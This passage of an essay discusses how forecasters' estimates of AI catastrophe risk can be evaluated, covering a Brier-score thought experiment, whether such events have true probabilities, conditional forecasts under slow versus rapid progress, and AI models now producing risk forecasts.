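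One such result would be very weak evidence of who was the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score.

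That number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their answers would differ only for events with probabilities below 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation, about 80,000 questions would then be enough, and only about 800 of them would concern such rare events. So it is possible to find out whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks in general. But this would not settle whether her skill with the rare events on her record extends to AI, where the original argument about reference classes still applies.

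Their thought experiment also assumes that each event has a true probability. If the AI catastrophe has no true probability, nobody can overestimate its probability. The complaint that forecasters exaggerate the risk would then have to mean that the evidence doesn't support such high credences, and people can argue about that without believing in chances.

Policymakers mostly need to compare options. Another reader of the essay used asteroids to show why a single probability isn't enough. If we were certain to deflect any large asteroid that approached, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect it. Similarly, someone may think an AI catastrophe unlikely because she expects governments to prevent it. In the Institute's survey, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective measures before so many people died.

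The Institute's questions about slow and rapid progress are more useful for this purpose. The experts' median for 2050 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, so someone who trusts the comparison has a reason to favour slower development even if she distrusts both numbers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slowing down, because worlds with slow and rapid progress may also differ in other ways.

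In September 2026, the Institute launched a dashboard on which a group of AI models regularly updates its estimates of catastrophic risks (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that the next task is to learn how quickly their performance declines on less typical ones. Kauk's results are a reason for caution, because models exposed to the same expert polls may agree with the experts and with each other without adding any evidence about the catastrophe.
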